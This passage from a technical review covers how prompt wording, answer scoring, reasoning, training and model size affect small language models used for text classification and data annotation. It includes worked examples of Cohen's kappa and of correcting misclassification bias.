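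The full prompts usually gave higher and steadier scores when the researchers compared label probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, they cut the spread in scores from 20–30 points to 2–3, while raising average accuracy by only about 3 points. But on AG News, every model did worse with the full prompts. Llama 3.2 3B and the older Llama 2 13B also did worse with them on film reviews and an emotion dataset. Most of these reversals occurred in base models, which can continue a sentence such as "All in all, the film was" but have not learned to follow instructions.

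Switching to the instruction-tuned version removed most of the reversals, except on AG News, and raised accuracy by 6 to 21 points with full prompts and by 1 to 15 with minimal ones. Adding two solved examples per class gave the most consistent improvement and made even the minimal prompts much steadier. A form of contextual calibration, which corrects for a model's prior preference among labels, worked almost as well, though its accuracy was up to 8 points lower than with the examples. Combining the two methods added little, which suggests that they correct the same problem.

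That fault seems to arise mostly when the model answers, not when it reads the text. Pecher and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the numbers inside each model's layers. On film reviews and news, this classifier found the right label almost equally well after either kind of prompt, so the model had represented the information it needed even when it failed to give the right label. On emotions and multiple-choice questions, minimal prompts also made the label harder to recover from these numbers.

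The full prompts in this study were only a sentence or two long and contained no definitions, so the reversals are not evidence that small models fail with long codebooks. The enriched codebook tested by He and colleagues was much longer, and it helped all four of their models.

### How much sensitivity comes from the readout

Some of the spread between paraphrases comes from choosing the answer by comparing the probabilities of the label words. In the minimal prompts, these probabilities were often between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹, because the model gave most of the probability to quite different words. A trivial change of wording can then change which label scores higher. When the models wrote freely instead, minimal prompts often scored below chance, because the models continued the text without naming a label.

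*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how the scoring method affects accuracy. Each model was given 12 templates that differed in wording and in answer format, such as letters or numbers. The results were scored once by comparing the probabilities of the options, and again by having another language model judge whether the written answer matched the right one. On hard science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates with the first method, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The lowest accuracy is no better than chance, so the first method must have failed almost completely on at least one template, even though the model still wrote correct answers.

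Almost all of Gemma's sensitivity on that test therefore came from the readout. The share varies by model, and Qwen2 7B was fairly steady with either method. A judge isn't essential, since on mathematics problems a careful parser that recognised equivalent answers gave results about as steady as the judge's. These tests covered question answering, so they don't measure the effect in text classification, where a list of label names already makes replies easier to parse.

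As with the reversed codebooks, accuracy can stay steady while individual labels change with the wording. Human annotators checked Gemma's answers to 50 of the science questions under all 12 templates. For 14% of the questions, Gemma was right under some templates and wrong under others. Anyone using a model to annotate data should therefore compare the individual labels from two paraphrases of the prompt, as well as the two accuracies.

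### Reasoning before the label

In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so a model that first writes "The battery failed, which is a product fault; the refund concerns the shop" can use that sentence when it chooses the label. Many newer models also have a built-in thinking mode, trained to produce much longer reasoning, that users can switch off.

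Reasoning improves ordinary text classification only slightly. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared direct answers with six ways of reasoning on five datasets, ranging from news topics to sarcasm. Plain chain-of-thought and a version that takes a majority vote over several sampled chains each typically added 1 to 3% on large models. More elaborate methods that explore branching lines of thought often did no better than direct answers and sometimes lowered the scores of small models. Many of the reasoning methods used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as direct answers.

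The effect of thinking modes depends on the task and the size of the model. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) tested five models, with thinking on and off, on sorting 1,500 astronomical events into five classes from images and text. With thinking on, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and the Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters gained 7 to 12 points. The Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 35 billion parameters did not gain significantly, although a test of this size could miss a gain of two or three points. Because the three Qwen models belong to one family, this is some of the better evidence that larger models benefit more from reasoning, but it comes from a single task that involves images.

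A harder text task showed no such benefit. In *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025), Qwen3 models assigned diagnosis codes to German descriptions of tumours. Thinking generally did not raise accuracy and often lowered it, though it slightly improved the score that gave credit for partly correct codes. It also took more than 100 times as long, so the researchers ran it on only a tenth of the test data. Choosing a code depends largely on knowing the coding system, and reasoning cannot supply a code the model has never learned. Thinking also did little to prevent formatting errors. On one type of question, the 32-billion-parameter model gave malformed answers 18% of the time with thinking and 22% without.

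The legal study is only an apparent exception. A prompt that Wang and colleagues call chain-of-thought raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 65.4% to 75.9%, and ten repeated runs averaged 74.7%. But the written reasoning cannot have improved the model's choice of label, because the prompt has the model give the label before the justification. The gain must come from other differences between the prompts. For instance, the new one required exactly one label per sentence in a fixed layout and left out the category definitions. The same prompt lowered the accuracy of two legal models with 7 billion parameters, from 52.1% to 38.0% and from 60.1% to 28.8%.

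An accuracy gain from reasoning may not be worth the extra computing time. If a direct answer takes 5 tokens and a reasoned one takes 250, labelling 100,000 reviews requires 25 million output tokens instead of half a million. A gain of two points would correct 2,000 labels. Running a larger model without reasoning may be a better use of the same computing time. In Cook and Song's tests, Gemma 4 31B scored about 7 points higher than Gemma 4 E4B when both answered directly.

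### What to try first on a small model

The easiest improvement is to use the instruction-tuned version of the model with a short instruction that lists every allowed label. If many replies are invalid or the model confuses particular categories, the next thing to try is adding solved examples. One example per category is a sensible start. The examples should come from the user's own data, use the exact reply format that the parser accepts, and not appear in the test set. If there are too many categories to include an example of each, examples from the pairs of categories that the model confuses are likely to help most.

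The user should then run the same labelled texts with and without the examples, and compare accuracy, the share of valid replies and the count of each label. A couple of hundred texts are enough to reveal a jump as large as Llama 3.1 8B's, but Dwivedi and Soni estimate that detecting a gain of 0.04 in macro-F1 takes at least 700. If the examples lower the score, it is worth trying a different selection or template once before going back to the prompt without them.

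Reasoning is worth testing last, mainly on tasks where the label depends on several rules or on facts scattered through the text. The prompt should specify reasoning first and the label last, and the token limit must leave room for both.

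## How training changes the size at which prompting works

In 2021, prompting seemed to need a model with tens of billions of parameters. Better training has since reduced the size needed, and it probably also explains part of the difference in accuracy between models of equal size.

### GPT-3 and the value of examples

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models of the same general design, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest became known as GPT-3. The table gives average scores for four of the models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, most of which require the model to choose between a few answers.

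| Parameters | No examples | 32 examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 40.6 | 50.2 | 9.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 49.6 | 60.0 | 10.4 |
| 13 billion | 54.4 | 66.9 | 12.5 |
| 175 billion | 58.2 | 73.2 | 15.0 |

Larger models gained more from the examples, although the gain did not rise evenly across the eight sizes. The smallest model scored higher with one example (54.4) than with 32.

Part of the gain from adding examples does not come from learning from them. One of the eight tasks, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Without examples, the smallest and largest models both scored zero on it, although guessing would give about 50%, so the problem must be in how the models answered or how the software read the answers. Excluding this task, the gain is about 4 points for the smallest model and 9 for the largest. The largest model therefore still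 gains more, and the ratio between the two gains is larger than with all eight tasks.

On ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, every model below 175 billion parameters scored at chance, even when the prompt included examples. Results like this made it seem plausible that prompting works only above a minimum model size.

### FLAN, Flan-T5 and the supposed minimum size

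Wei, Bosma and colleagues introduced an early form of instruction tuning in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They rewrote 62 datasets as instructions, trained a 137-billion-parameter model on them, and tested it on types of task left out of the training. The resulting model, FLAN, did much better than the original model on most of the new tasks.

The researchers then repeated the experiment at five model sizes. On unseen tasks, instruction tuning helped the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but hurt those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. The researchers suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks had used up the small models' capacity.

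That explanation did not last long. In 2022 Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google released Flan-T5, a family of instruction-tuned models. The language model catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) lists five sizes, from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. In *The Flan Collection* (2023), Longpre, Hou and colleagues examined why the family worked so well by taking one T5 model with 3 billion parameters and changing only its instruction data. The table gives its accuracy on the MMLU exam questions, where guessing scores 25%.

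| Instruction data | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full 2022 collection | 50.3% | 52.4% |
| Without few-shot prompts | 47.3% | 38.7% |
| Without reversed tasks | 41.7% | 41.2% |
| Original FLAN collection of 2021 | 41.4% | 34.8% |
| Super-Natural Instructions, another public collection | 35.6% | 31.1% |

In a reversed task, the model receives the answer and produces the question or text. Removing these tasks lowered the model's score by about 9 to 11 points. Training on few-shot prompts also improved its answers to prompts without examples. When trained on the full collection, the model outscored OPT-IML-Max, an instruction-tuned model with 175 billion parameters, which reached 49.1% without examples and 47.1% with them.

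The researchers also varied the number of training tasks from 8 to more than 1,800. Only the smallest T5 model stopped improving on MMLU before the full set. T5-Base, with about 250 million parameters, was still improving. If 40 tasks had used up the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters, 1,800 should have been far too many for T5-Base, which is about a thirtieth of that size.

Flan-T5's results disprove a universal minimum size, but they don't explain why the small FLAN models did poorly. T5 has a different design, with one part that processes the prompt and another that generates the answer, and such models typically gain more from further training. The data and the original training also differed.

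Size still affects accuracy when the training is the same. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) tested Flan-T5 on labelling features of Indian English. Without examples, macro-F1 rose from 0.002 for the smallest model to 0.045, 0.234, 0.248 and 0.303 for the larger ones. Random guessing scores 0.033, so the two smallest models were of no practical use on this task. The largest model's score fell to 0.002 with three examples in the prompt but returned to 0.299 with five. The three examples more likely disrupted the form of its answers than its knowledge of the dialect, since the score recovered when more were added.

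### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which models stayed near chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, because nobody could predict it from the smaller models' scores. Their list included classifying toxic comments, which appeared at 7.1 billion parameters in the Gopher family, and benefiting from instruction tuning, which appeared at 68 billion in FLAN.

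GPT-3 performed at chance on the Word in Context task when given one example, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without the design change they had proposed.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most sudden jumps in performance with model size come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*. If the digits are independent, the whole answer is right with probability *p*⁵. A steady improvement in *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 can then look like a sudden jump, because the score goes from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59.

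The researchers confirmed this on arithmetic with GPT-3 models. Counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers turned the jump into a steady improvement, and a larger test set showed that even the small models were above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match with the answer, and the other only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. Most classification studies use the second rule or something close to it.

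### One review at six model sizes

Suppose six models of one family classify the battery review, and the right label is "negative". The gap is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one:

gap = ln P(negative) − ln P(positive)

With only two labels, the correct label has a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)). In this invented example, the gap rises by 0.12 each time the model doubles in size.

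| Parameters | Gap | Probability of right label | Score on this review | Accuracy, varied reviews | Accuracy, similar reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | −0.30 | 0.426 | 0 | 31% | 0.1% |
| 2 billion | −0.18 | 0.455 | 0 | 38% | 4% |
| 4 billion | −0.06 | 0.485 | 0 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 billion | +0.06 | 0.515 | 1 | 54% | 73% |
| 16 billion | +0.18 | 0.545 | 1 | 62% | 96% |
| 32 billion | +0.30 | 0.574 | 1 | 69% | 99.9% |

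The probability of the right label rises by about three points at each step, but the score on this review jumps from 0 to 1 between 4 and 8 billion parameters.

A dataset contains many reviews, and the gap for each one crosses zero at a different model size. The last two columns assume that the gaps follow a bell curve centred on the value in the table. If the reviews vary widely in difficulty (a standard deviation of 0.6), their gaps cross zero over a wide range of sizes, and accuracy climbs gently. If the reviews are nearly alike (a standard deviation of 0.1), most of their gaps cross zero at about the same size, and accuracy still jumps.

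The gap is more informative to a user than the score. A small model that narrowly prefers the wrong label may need only a solved example or a correction for its prior preference, while a model with a gap of −3 probably needs replacing.

### Evidence that some jumps are real

Changing the scoring rule does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, during training. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer, and the Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities) all stayed flat at first, then began to improve when the model's error in predicting ordinary text fell below a certain level.

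Some of the smoother measures also have problems. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) took the error count that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had used for arithmetic and applied it to unscrambling words. The count barely distinguished easy words from hard ones, so a smooth curve on this measure is poor evidence of steady progress. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, still treats it as disputed whether these abilities appear suddenly.

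The two sides of the dispute partly agree. Wei, Tay and colleagues also found that small models' probabilities improved while their accuracy stayed flat, and they warned that better training could lower any threshold. If the threshold depends on how well a model predicts text, a small model can also reach it through longer training. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model gained an ability without changing size when it learned to use option letters partway through training.

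### When the right label gains probability and still loses

With three or more labels, a prediction can change from right to wrong even when the right label gains probability. Suppose the right label is "product fault", and a shop's smaller model gives it 0.40, "service" 0.30 and "product price" 0.30. A larger model gives them 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, so it wrongly predicts "service" because it has moved probability there from "product price".

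In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how the scoring method affects the relationship between scale and performance, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the computing power used in training and the model's score. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. That share fell to 40% when they divided the right answer's probability by the total probability of the listed options. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

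The researchers warn that these shifts do not cancel out over a whole dataset. A shift changes accuracy only when it moves a wrong option above or below the right one, and these two changes may not be equally common. This limits the smoothing in the invented example, which assumed a steadily rising gap. The problem is probably worse with 77 types of bank enquiry than with two sentiments, because several labels may be nearly as likely as the right one. Results from the 1- and 4-billion-parameter versions of a model may therefore be a poor guide to the accuracy of the 12-billion version.

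### How developers train small models now

Developers now train small models on far more text than they once did. A common rule for a fixed computing budget is to use about 20 tokens per parameter, or 20 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested, was trained on 3 trillion tokens, 150 times as many. Reaching a given accuracy this way takes more computing than necessary during training, but the developer pays for training only once, and a small model is cheaper every time someone uses it.

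A standard approximation shows what the extra text amounts to:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For this OLMo model, the result is 1.8 × 10²² operations. Wei, Tay and colleagues give 2.3 × 10²² for the GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters. The GPT-3 model is 13 times larger but took a similar amount of computation to train, so a threshold measured in computation is a poor guide to the size a model needs today.

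The second change is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". Ordinary training shows the student only which token came next in a text. The teacher can also supply its probabilities for all the other tokens. Training then reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities, which developers often measure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. One form of it is

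divergence = Σᵢ P_teacher(*i*) × ln [ P_teacher(*i*) / P_student(*i*) ]

For the battery review, suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 0.80 to "negative", 0.15 to "positive" and 0.05 to everything else, while the student assigns 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20. The divergence is about 0.15, and it would be zero if the student matched the teacher. The student learns to label the review negative and to treat "positive" as a reasonable second choice.

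Google's report on *Gemma 2* (2024) directly tests distillation. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks with ordinary training and 67.7 with distillation from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. Size still mattered somewhat, since the 2-billion-parameter Gemma models were slightly more sensitive to prompt format than the larger ones.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes distillation at a later stage, after the model has learned from ordinary text. It has two phases:

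1. The student trains on replies that larger models wrote, some with a thinking mode and some without.
2. The student writes its own replies, and training moves its token probabilities toward those of Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

In the second phase, the student receives corrections on the kind of text it produces, including its own mistakes. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) states that Alibaba used the same procedure for the smaller models in a later family that also handles images.

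Distillation complicates comparisons within a family. The Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters are all students, while the 32-billion-parameter model is one of the teachers. When Cook and Song compared Qwen3 14B with Qwen3 32B, the models differed in training as well as size.

### The same 0.6B model with and without decision training

Ibrahim and Zaki provide a rare comparison in which only the training differs. They tested the base version of Qwen3-0.6B and a decision model built from it, with identical option-letter scoring. The training rewarded the model according to a simple rule:

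reward = outcome − probability given to the chosen option

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that gives its choice a probability of 0.7 gains 0.3 if it is right and loses 0.7 if it is wrong. If it is right 70% of the time, its average reward is zero, so confidence alone does not raise the reward.

The training raised the median macro-F1 from 0.278 to 0.361. Scores rose on 14 of the 17 tasks that both models could attempt and fell on the other three. One of these was the toxic conversations task, where the training may have caused single-label collapse. The table shows some of the other changes and the random baselines.

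| Task | Random guessing | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion in single texts | 0.143 | 0.063 | 0.392 |
| Misinformation | 0.500 | 0.342 | 0.602 |
| Emotion | 0.167 | 0.281 | 0.497 |
| Power between speakers | 0.495 | 0.437 | 0.388 |

The base model beat random guessing on only three of the 17 tasks. The trained model beat it on eight and did worse than guessing on the other nine. A change in training can therefore make a model of this size useful for some tasks. The study didn't include the ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-0.6B, so the gain may come mostly from learning to answer with letters, which instruction tuning also teaches, rather than from the special reward.

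### Why equal-sized families still differ

None of these experiments explains why Qwen3-4B does so much better than Phi-4-mini in Aarab's benchmark. The two models' developers chose different texts, training lengths, teachers and instruction data, and any of these could matter. Similar differences appeared among earlier models. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. Wei, Tay and colleagues suggested that having more code and more languages in its training data may have helped PaLM, but testing every difference separately would have cost too much.

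Some models may also have been trained on test data. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suspected this of INCITE, a model family whose results did not fit the pattern of the others. Instruction tuning makes the problem harder to avoid because its data often includes public classification datasets, such as the sentiment analysis data in FLAN's training collection. A model tuned on labelled film reviews may do well on a "zero-shot" film review benchmark without being any better at applying a new user's categories.

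A developer would have to train several small models from the same starting point to separate these causes, changing one ingredient at a time and testing every model with the same prompts and readout. Longpre and colleagues did this for instruction data, but they tested exam questions and reasoning more than text classification. Someone choosing between two 4-billion-parameter models can at least rule out memorised answers by testing both on private texts they labelled themselves.

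## Small models as annotators: agreement with people and errors in conclusions

Researchers usually label texts to answer a broader question, such as how common a topic is or how two groups of authors differ, and a model that labels most texts correctly can still give them the wrong answer. The use of language models as annotators spread after 2023, when Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli reported that ChatGPT labelled texts better than crowd workers, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Small open-weight models also let researchers keep confidential texts on their own computers.

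### Cohen's kappa

Many tasks have no certain right answer, so researchers check an annotator against other annotators. The simplest measure is the share of texts to which both give the same label, but some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa removes the lucky part:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose a person and a model each decide whether 100 reviews report a product fault.

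| | Model: fault | Model: no fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: fault | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Person: no fault | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 92 reviews. If each had marked a random 10% of the reviews as faults, they would have agreed on "fault" for 1% and on "no fault" for 81%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56. If each had marked half of the reviews as faults, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84.

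When a category is rare, raw agreement therefore overstates how well coders agree. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two language models coded about 62,000 replies for a category that applied to roughly 5% of them. They agreed on 97% of the replies, but kappa was 0.60.

Researchers often interpret kappa using a scale from 1977, which *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives in full: up to 0.20 is slight agreement, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Many studies treat 0.67 as the minimum for drawing conclusions. These cut-offs are conventions and stay the same whatever the labels are used for.

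### Small and large models beside human annotators

*LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with two trained people at identifying which of 17 story elements appeared in each of 64 spoken retellings of picture stories. The two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.872. Average kappa with the two people was 0.794 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.751 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.725 for Qwen3-max-preview, but only 0.530 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that can run locally. DeepSeek had trained that model on DeepSeek-R1's output, so distillation did not pass on all of DeepSeek-R1's skill.

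| Story element | Two people | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1.000 | 0.966 | 0.867 |
| Location | 0.905 | 0.559 | 0.791 |
| Outcome | 0.888 | 0.857 | 0.718 |
| Reaction | 0.924 | 0.774 | 0.493 |
| Goal | 0.853 | 0.791 | 0.280 |
| Initiating event | 0.747 | 0.751 | 0.309 |
| Attempt | 0.730 | 0.630 | 0.308 |

The 14B model did well on elements that speakers name outright, such as "one day" or "in the park", and did better than its teacher on location. It did badly where the label depends on a fine distinction, as in one story where a dog "wanted to eat" some sausages (a goal), "was grabbing" them (an attempt) and "ate" them (an outcome). A single average for the whole task would hide that the model could be trusted with some of the labels.

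Zhao and colleagues then had DeepSeek-R1 annotate all 414 stories in their collection and had people check every file. They report a total of 24 hours, compared with 69 hours for fully manual work. People who see a model's label first may be inclined to accept it, so the checked labels are less independent than labels made from scratch.

The gap between small and large models was also wide in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026). Seven models labelled features of rituals, such as dancing or psychological discomfort, in 567 descriptions from 73 cultures. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B had average F1 scores below 0.25. Each of the other models with reported results had a best score between 0.37 and 0.41, and GPT-OSS with 120 billion parameters did as well as DeepSeek V3.1 with 671 billion. Size therefore helped up to a point,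 but no model was close to accurate enough to replace an expert.

Llama 3.2 3B nearly collapsed to a single label on six features about people moving or singing in unison, answering "present" in more than 98% of the cases where the feature was absent. Two people who coded these features had a kappa of 0.57, and the models' average kappa with one another was 0.23, so a majority vote among several models would not have helped much. The human coders tended to overlook features, with an average false negative rate of 51%. Since a single expert coded nearly all the features in the main dataset, some of the models' apparent false alarms there may be features that the expert missed.

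Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) reached a different conclusion about size in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*. They tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla comments with six labels, five for kinds of hate speech and one for harmless comments. They told each model to answer as an annotator with a particular identity and checked whether the label changed. Qwen2.5 7B changed as few as 0.86% of its labels when the identity switched between "female" and "not female". GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 31.45% when it switched between "journalist" and "not journalist". No model met the researchers' standard for a human-like annotator.

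This is weaker evidence against an effect of size than it seems, because the sizes given for the OpenAI and Google models are guesses and GPT-3.5 Turbo is older than Qwen2.5. Meta's Llama models with 3, 8 and 11 billion parameters were all in the least reliable of the three groups, while the 70-billion-parameter model was in the middle group. The results do show that a 7-billion-parameter model can be more reliable than a larger model from another family.

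### Testing whether a model can replace a person

A kappa of 0.53 or 0.79 is not enough to show whether a model is good enough, because people also disagree with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the model directly with human annotators. The test requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 texts, which comes to 150 to 300 labels with three people.

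1. The researcher sets one person's labels aside.
2. For each text, the researcher checks whether the model's label or that person's label matches the remaining people better. A tie counts for both.
3. A statistical test shows whether the model does at least as well as the person, minus an allowance for the higher cost of human work. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts.
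4. The researcher repeats this for every person. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose one person labels the battery review "service" and two others label it "product fault". If the model also answers "product fault", it scores higher than the first person on this review because it agrees with the other two.

Eight of Calderon and colleagues' ten datasets were text. Without solved examples, GPT-4o passed on six of the eight, Llama 3.1 8B on three and Mistral 7B on one. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial model, also passed on three. The allowance makes passing easier, since a model can be somewhat worse than an expert and still win.

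*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removed the requirement that the same people label every text. The test draws three human labels per text, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how agreement changes. The model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%, with allowance for sampling error. About 100 texts are often enough. In the table, a pass means that the model passed with at least one of up to five prompting methods.

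| Model | Datasets passed | Datasets tried |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4 | 12 |
| Qwen3 14B | 5 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 20 |

Models tested on more than 12 datasets also labelled images, and Gemini labelled audio and video too, so rows with different totals are not strictly comparable. Keeping the best of several prompts also gives every model extra chances to pass by luck. Even so, Gemma 3 12B matched a current commercial model, while the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was far behind.

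The task mattered at least as much as the model. Every model passed the test on restaurant reviews and failed it on a dataset about loneliness. On the reviews, replacing one person with Llama 3.2 3B raised agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.72 to 0.78. On the loneliness data, people agreed at 0.90, and replacing one of them lowered agreement to 0.57 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.18 with Qwen3 8B.

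Such a test is mainly a low-effort way to find out that a weak annotator should not be used. It does not improve any labels, and it cannot detect an error that the model and the people share. It also becomes uninformative when people hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2.

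### How a true share of 10% becomes 17%

Suppose 10% of a shop's 10,000 reviews report a product fault. The model marks 80% of these reviews, so its sensitivity, or recall for this category, is 0.80. It leaves 90% of the fault-free reviews unmarked, so its specificity is 0.90.

- Of the 1,000 reviews with a fault, the model marks 800.
- Of the 9,000 without one, it marks 900 by mistake.

The model therefore reports 1,700 faults, or 17%, although 89% of its labels are right. False alarms outnumber missed faults because there are nine times as many chances for a false alarm. With these error rates, the reported share is too high when the true share is below one third and too low when it is above.

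Classification errors distort results most when the category is rare. If one review in 1,000 reported an injury, a classifier with a specificity of 0.99 would produce about ten false alarms for every real case. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searched police crash reports for harm to pregnant women. It avoided this problem by applying its correction only to a preselected group of reports in which such cases were much more common.

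If the error rates are known, the true share can be recovered. The reported share consists of correct marks and false alarms:

reported = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true share, which gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

true = (reported + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

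For the shop, this is (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.70 = 10%.

The correction fixes the total but not the individual labels, so the shop still doesn't know which 900 reviews the model marked by mistake. The correction also becomes unreliable for a weak annotator, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports, because the denominator shrinks. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.60 each, the denominator is 0.20, and any error in the reported share becomes five times as large. If a model gives every text the same label, the denominator is zero and the correction can't recover the true share.

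### When error rates differ between groups

Most studies compare groups. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) shows that if the error rates are the same in both groups, the reported difference equals the true one multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). The shop's model would shrink every difference between two brands to 70% of its true size. This makes real differences harder to detect, but it does not tend to create false ones or reverse real ones.

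Unequal error rates can do both. Suppose customers of brand A often joke about faults, so the model's specificity is 0.90 for brand A but 0.95 for brand B. Its sensitivity is 0.80 for both brands.

| Case | True share, A | True share, B | Reported, A | Reported, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal specificity of 0.90, B has more faults | 10% | 20% | 17% | 24% |
| Unequal specificity, no difference | 10% | 10% | 17% | 12.5% |
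| Unequal specificity, B has more faults | 10% | 12% | 17% | 14% |

In the second row, the model creates a false difference of 4.5 points between the brands. This difference would be statistically significant with 1,000 reviews per brand, and labelling more reviews would make it look more certain. In the third row, the brand with fewer faults appears to have more.

In the second row, correcting both brands with the same average specificity of 0.925 would give 13.1% for A and 6.9% for B, increasing the false difference from 4.5 to 6.2 points. Each brand needs its own error rates, and estimating them takes many more human labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied separate corrections to two groups of conversations and produced a range for the difference from −14.6 to +19.7 points, too wide to show which group was ahead.

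Goodall and colleagues' models, for example, had lower F1 scores on texts about Oceania than on texts about most other regions, so a comparison of rituals across regions would partly reflect where the models make mistakes.

### Large Language Model Hacking: how often the conclusion is wrong

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a study's result. They collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 social science datasets, including hate speech, stance and party manifestos, and formed 2,361 hypotheses about them. A typical hypothesis is that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same logistic regression with human labels and with a model's labels, then compared the conclusions at the 0.05 significance level. Eighteen models with five to seven prompts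 per task produced 13 million labels.

The study distinguishes four errors:

- A Type I error is a significant difference that the human labels do not show.
- A Type II error is a missed difference.
- A Type S error is a significant difference in the wrong direction.
- A Type M error is a difference in the right direction but of the wrong size.

The overall risk, (Type I + Type II + Type S) / 2, averages the error rates for hypotheses with and without a true difference. The Type M column shows how far, on average, the estimated size of a correctly detected difference was from its true size.

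| Model | Wrong conclusion | Type I | Type II | Type S | Type M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 31% | 53% | 16% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46% | 33% | 46% | 13% | 70% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 43% | 27% | 50% | 9% | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42% | 31% | 44% | 10% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41% | 31% | 41% | 9% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39% | 31% | 38% | 8% | 57% |
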